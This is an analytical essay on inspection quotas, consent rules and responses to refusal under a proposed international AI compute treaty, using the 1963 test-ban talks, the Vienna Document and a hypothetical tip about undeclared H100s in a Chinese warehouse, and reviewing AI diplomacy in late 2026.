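*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the introduction to the book's treaty, describes the numbers in the text, including the limit of 20, as best guesses. Governments have argued over much smaller numbers. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven.

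Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would provide reassurance, but they would also give spies an opportunity. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

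To see what the four extra inspections might have achieved, suppose instruments recorded 30 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose at random which ones to inspect.

| Secret tests among the 30 tremors | Chance that three inspections reach at least one | Chance that seven inspections reach at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 43% | 76% |

The larger quota helps considerably, especially against a state that cheats repeatedly. But a tip identifying the right tremor would have raised the chance to 100% with a single inspection. Governments that expect good tips can therefore accept a smaller quota.

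A quota can also make inspections seem less hostile. Under the Vienna Document, military transparency rules that European and North American governments first adopted in 1990, a state must accept up to three inspections a year, but no more than one from the same country. Officers carried out these inspections regularly for decades without implying that the host had broken a rule.

The Vienna Document is an imperfect model for an AI treaty. Its inspectors look at troops and exercises, not computer files, and the host may keep them away from sensitive places. Regular visits did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but they do show that governments can get used to foreign inspectors if visits are frequent and nobody has to make an accusation first.

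MIRI's quota only caps the number of inspections at 20. The council would still have to approve each one on the basis of "credible information", so each would remain an accusation. Under the Vienna Document, a state can use its quota without asking a council or giving evidence of a violation.

An AI treaty could include both kinds of quota. Each state might have the right to visit another two or three times a year without a vote or a stated reason, and could request more visits if it had evidence. A government with a tip could then follow it up on one of the visits that need no reason, without revealing the tip. But a visit to a warehouse would probably suggest a tip unless the government also visited some warehouses in years when it had none.

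Under any quota, a country can cheat without risking another quota inspection once the year's visits are used up. If a country received its last allowed inspection of the year in March, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish more than 20 forbidden training runs before January. Releasing the visits a few at a time through the year would shorten that period. A limit on visits from any one state, like the Vienna Document's, would also stop an ally from using up the quota by inspecting clean sites.

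### A tip about a warehouse in China

Suppose the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is in force. A Chinese engineer tells an American diplomat that a warehouse in China holds 2,000 undeclared H100s and that a training run began there that morning. The run will reach the forbidden 10<sup>24</sup> operations in just under six days at the speed assumed for the draft's other clusters. Satellite pictures show new cooling equipment, and the United States requests an inspection.

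China may agree to an inspection. If a company hid the chips from the government, Beijing has its own reasons to want them found and can blame the company for the violation. If the warehouse holds no hidden chips, an inspection clears China of suspicion. A consensus rule can therefore work well against a private project, even in a country with a veto.

If the Chinese government is running the project, it would do better to delay an inspection than to refuse it. It could ask the United States to use the draft's clarification procedure first, which allows five days for an explanation. Even if the council then approved the inspection immediately, China would have another 24 hours to open the site. The inspectors would arrive after six days, when the run had just finished and someone could already have copied the model abroad. Daley cautions that detection at this stage gives the other side information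 but no advance warning.

The United States should request the inspection immediately, as the draft permits, and ask for an explanation at the same time. The agreement should also treat a missed deadline as a refusal, whether the stated reason is a visa problem, a closed airport or a dispute about an inspector's name.

China might instead offer to open the warehouse if the United States opens a military data center that China has long suspected. This could be good, because both sides would learn something and a few successful exchanges might make inspections more routine. But the American president might refuse on national security grounds, as American law already allows for chemical weapons inspections. China would then have a respectable excuse to keep the warehouse closed. It would be better for the council to decide each request separately, so that a counter-request could not delay the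 original one.

### What a refusal proves

If China votes against the inspection, it does not break the agreement, because the draft gives it that right. The United States could not point to a clear breach, whereas the IAEA's Board could when North Korea kept inspectors out in 1993. Under a red-light or majority rule, China could lose the vote, and refusing to let inspectors in would then violate its duty to give access.

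Even an unlawful refusal would not prove that the warehouse held chips. How strongly it suggests a violation depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose the tip alone makes a violation 38% likely, as in the earlier example, and a guilty state would refuse 80% of the time.

| How often an innocent state would refuse | Probability of a violation after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 91% |
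| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 55% |

An innocent government might often keep foreigners out of a military or intelligence site, so a refusal there is weaker evidence of a violation than a refusal at a commercial warehouse. Managed access can make refusals more informative. For example, if inspectors from a neutral country offered to count the servers without touching them, an innocent state would have much less reason to object, so a refusal would be far more suspicious.

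Other governments should treat a refusal as proof of a breach if the state had a duty to give access, but only as evidence that it is hiding a computing cluster. The refusal could justify penalties, but an attack on the warehouse it closed to inspectors would need much stronger evidence of what was inside.

### Which responses are credible?

The council could respond to a violation with extra monitoring, an order to give up chips, or a call for sanctions. But it first has to determine that a violation occurred, and its decisions need consensus. China could therefore block both the inspection and any later penalty.

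The United States would have better options that didn't need China's agreement. Its inspectors could withhold approval from China's monitored training runs until someone had checked the warehouse. It could also block sales of chip-making equipment to China, because those sales need the council's consensus. It could impose both measures quickly and lift them as soon as China opened the site. But China could retaliate in the same way, so the measures would hurt the United States too, and they wouldn't stop the run in the warehouse.

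Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. If both sides agreed on these penalties before they knew who would face them, it would be harder to call them acts of hostility, and a government that had promised to respond would find it harder to ignore a violation.

The draft also lets a state attack AI hardware as a last resort, and the council reviews the attack only after it has begun. The United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect the warehouse, but could bomb it without that consent. A treaty should make an inspection at least as easy to authorise as an attack, because an attack is more dangerous.

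Scher and colleagues argue that a credible threat of force is necessary to deter a reckless project, and their draft asks states not to retaliate against measured attacks. That threat may be believable against a small country, but hardly against the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither would be likely to accept a missile strike on its territory as measured. An attack could also prevent any inspection, as it has so far at Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

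### The politics of late 2026

Governments are talking about AI risks more than before, but none of the agreements they reached in late 2026 lets inspectors into a suspected site. On 9 November, political leaders and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

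In the declaration, policymakers promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could produce more tips, but the declaration creates no inspectorate to act on them. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help with international alerts about serious incidents.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A year is very little time to negotiate inspections. Daley notes that the experts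 who designed the test-ban treaty's monitoring spent two decades developing and testing their ideas.

The United States seems less willing than China to accept global rules. When the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed such rules and Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September, Trump had brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Xi's call for coordination is not an offer to admit inspectors. Another obstacle, Daley's analysis suggests, is that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI has little to gain from giving its rival early warning.

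In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They remained divided over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That dispute is a serious obstacle to an inspection system, which would need both countries to disclose where their chips are.

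If the two powers agree on inspections, these politics favour something like the paper's rule, in which neither can outvote the other. Starting with a few visits that neither can refuse would be better than giving each a veto over every inspection. Each country could choose two or three of the other's declared data centers a year and count the chips, without alleging a violation. These visits would give both governments practice in admitting inspectors before a serious tip arrived, though they would not find chips hidden in an undeclared warehouse.

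Other countries don't have to wait for them. The governments that signed the Paris Call could try a red-light rule among themselves, starting with practice inspections like the ones Britain held at its own sites before the chemical treaty. Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing by agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to learn what monitoring can detect and which secrets it reveals. It would be useful to include an invented tip in such a test, so the organisers could measure how long the inspectors took to reach the right room and whether the hosts could guess who had supplied the tip.
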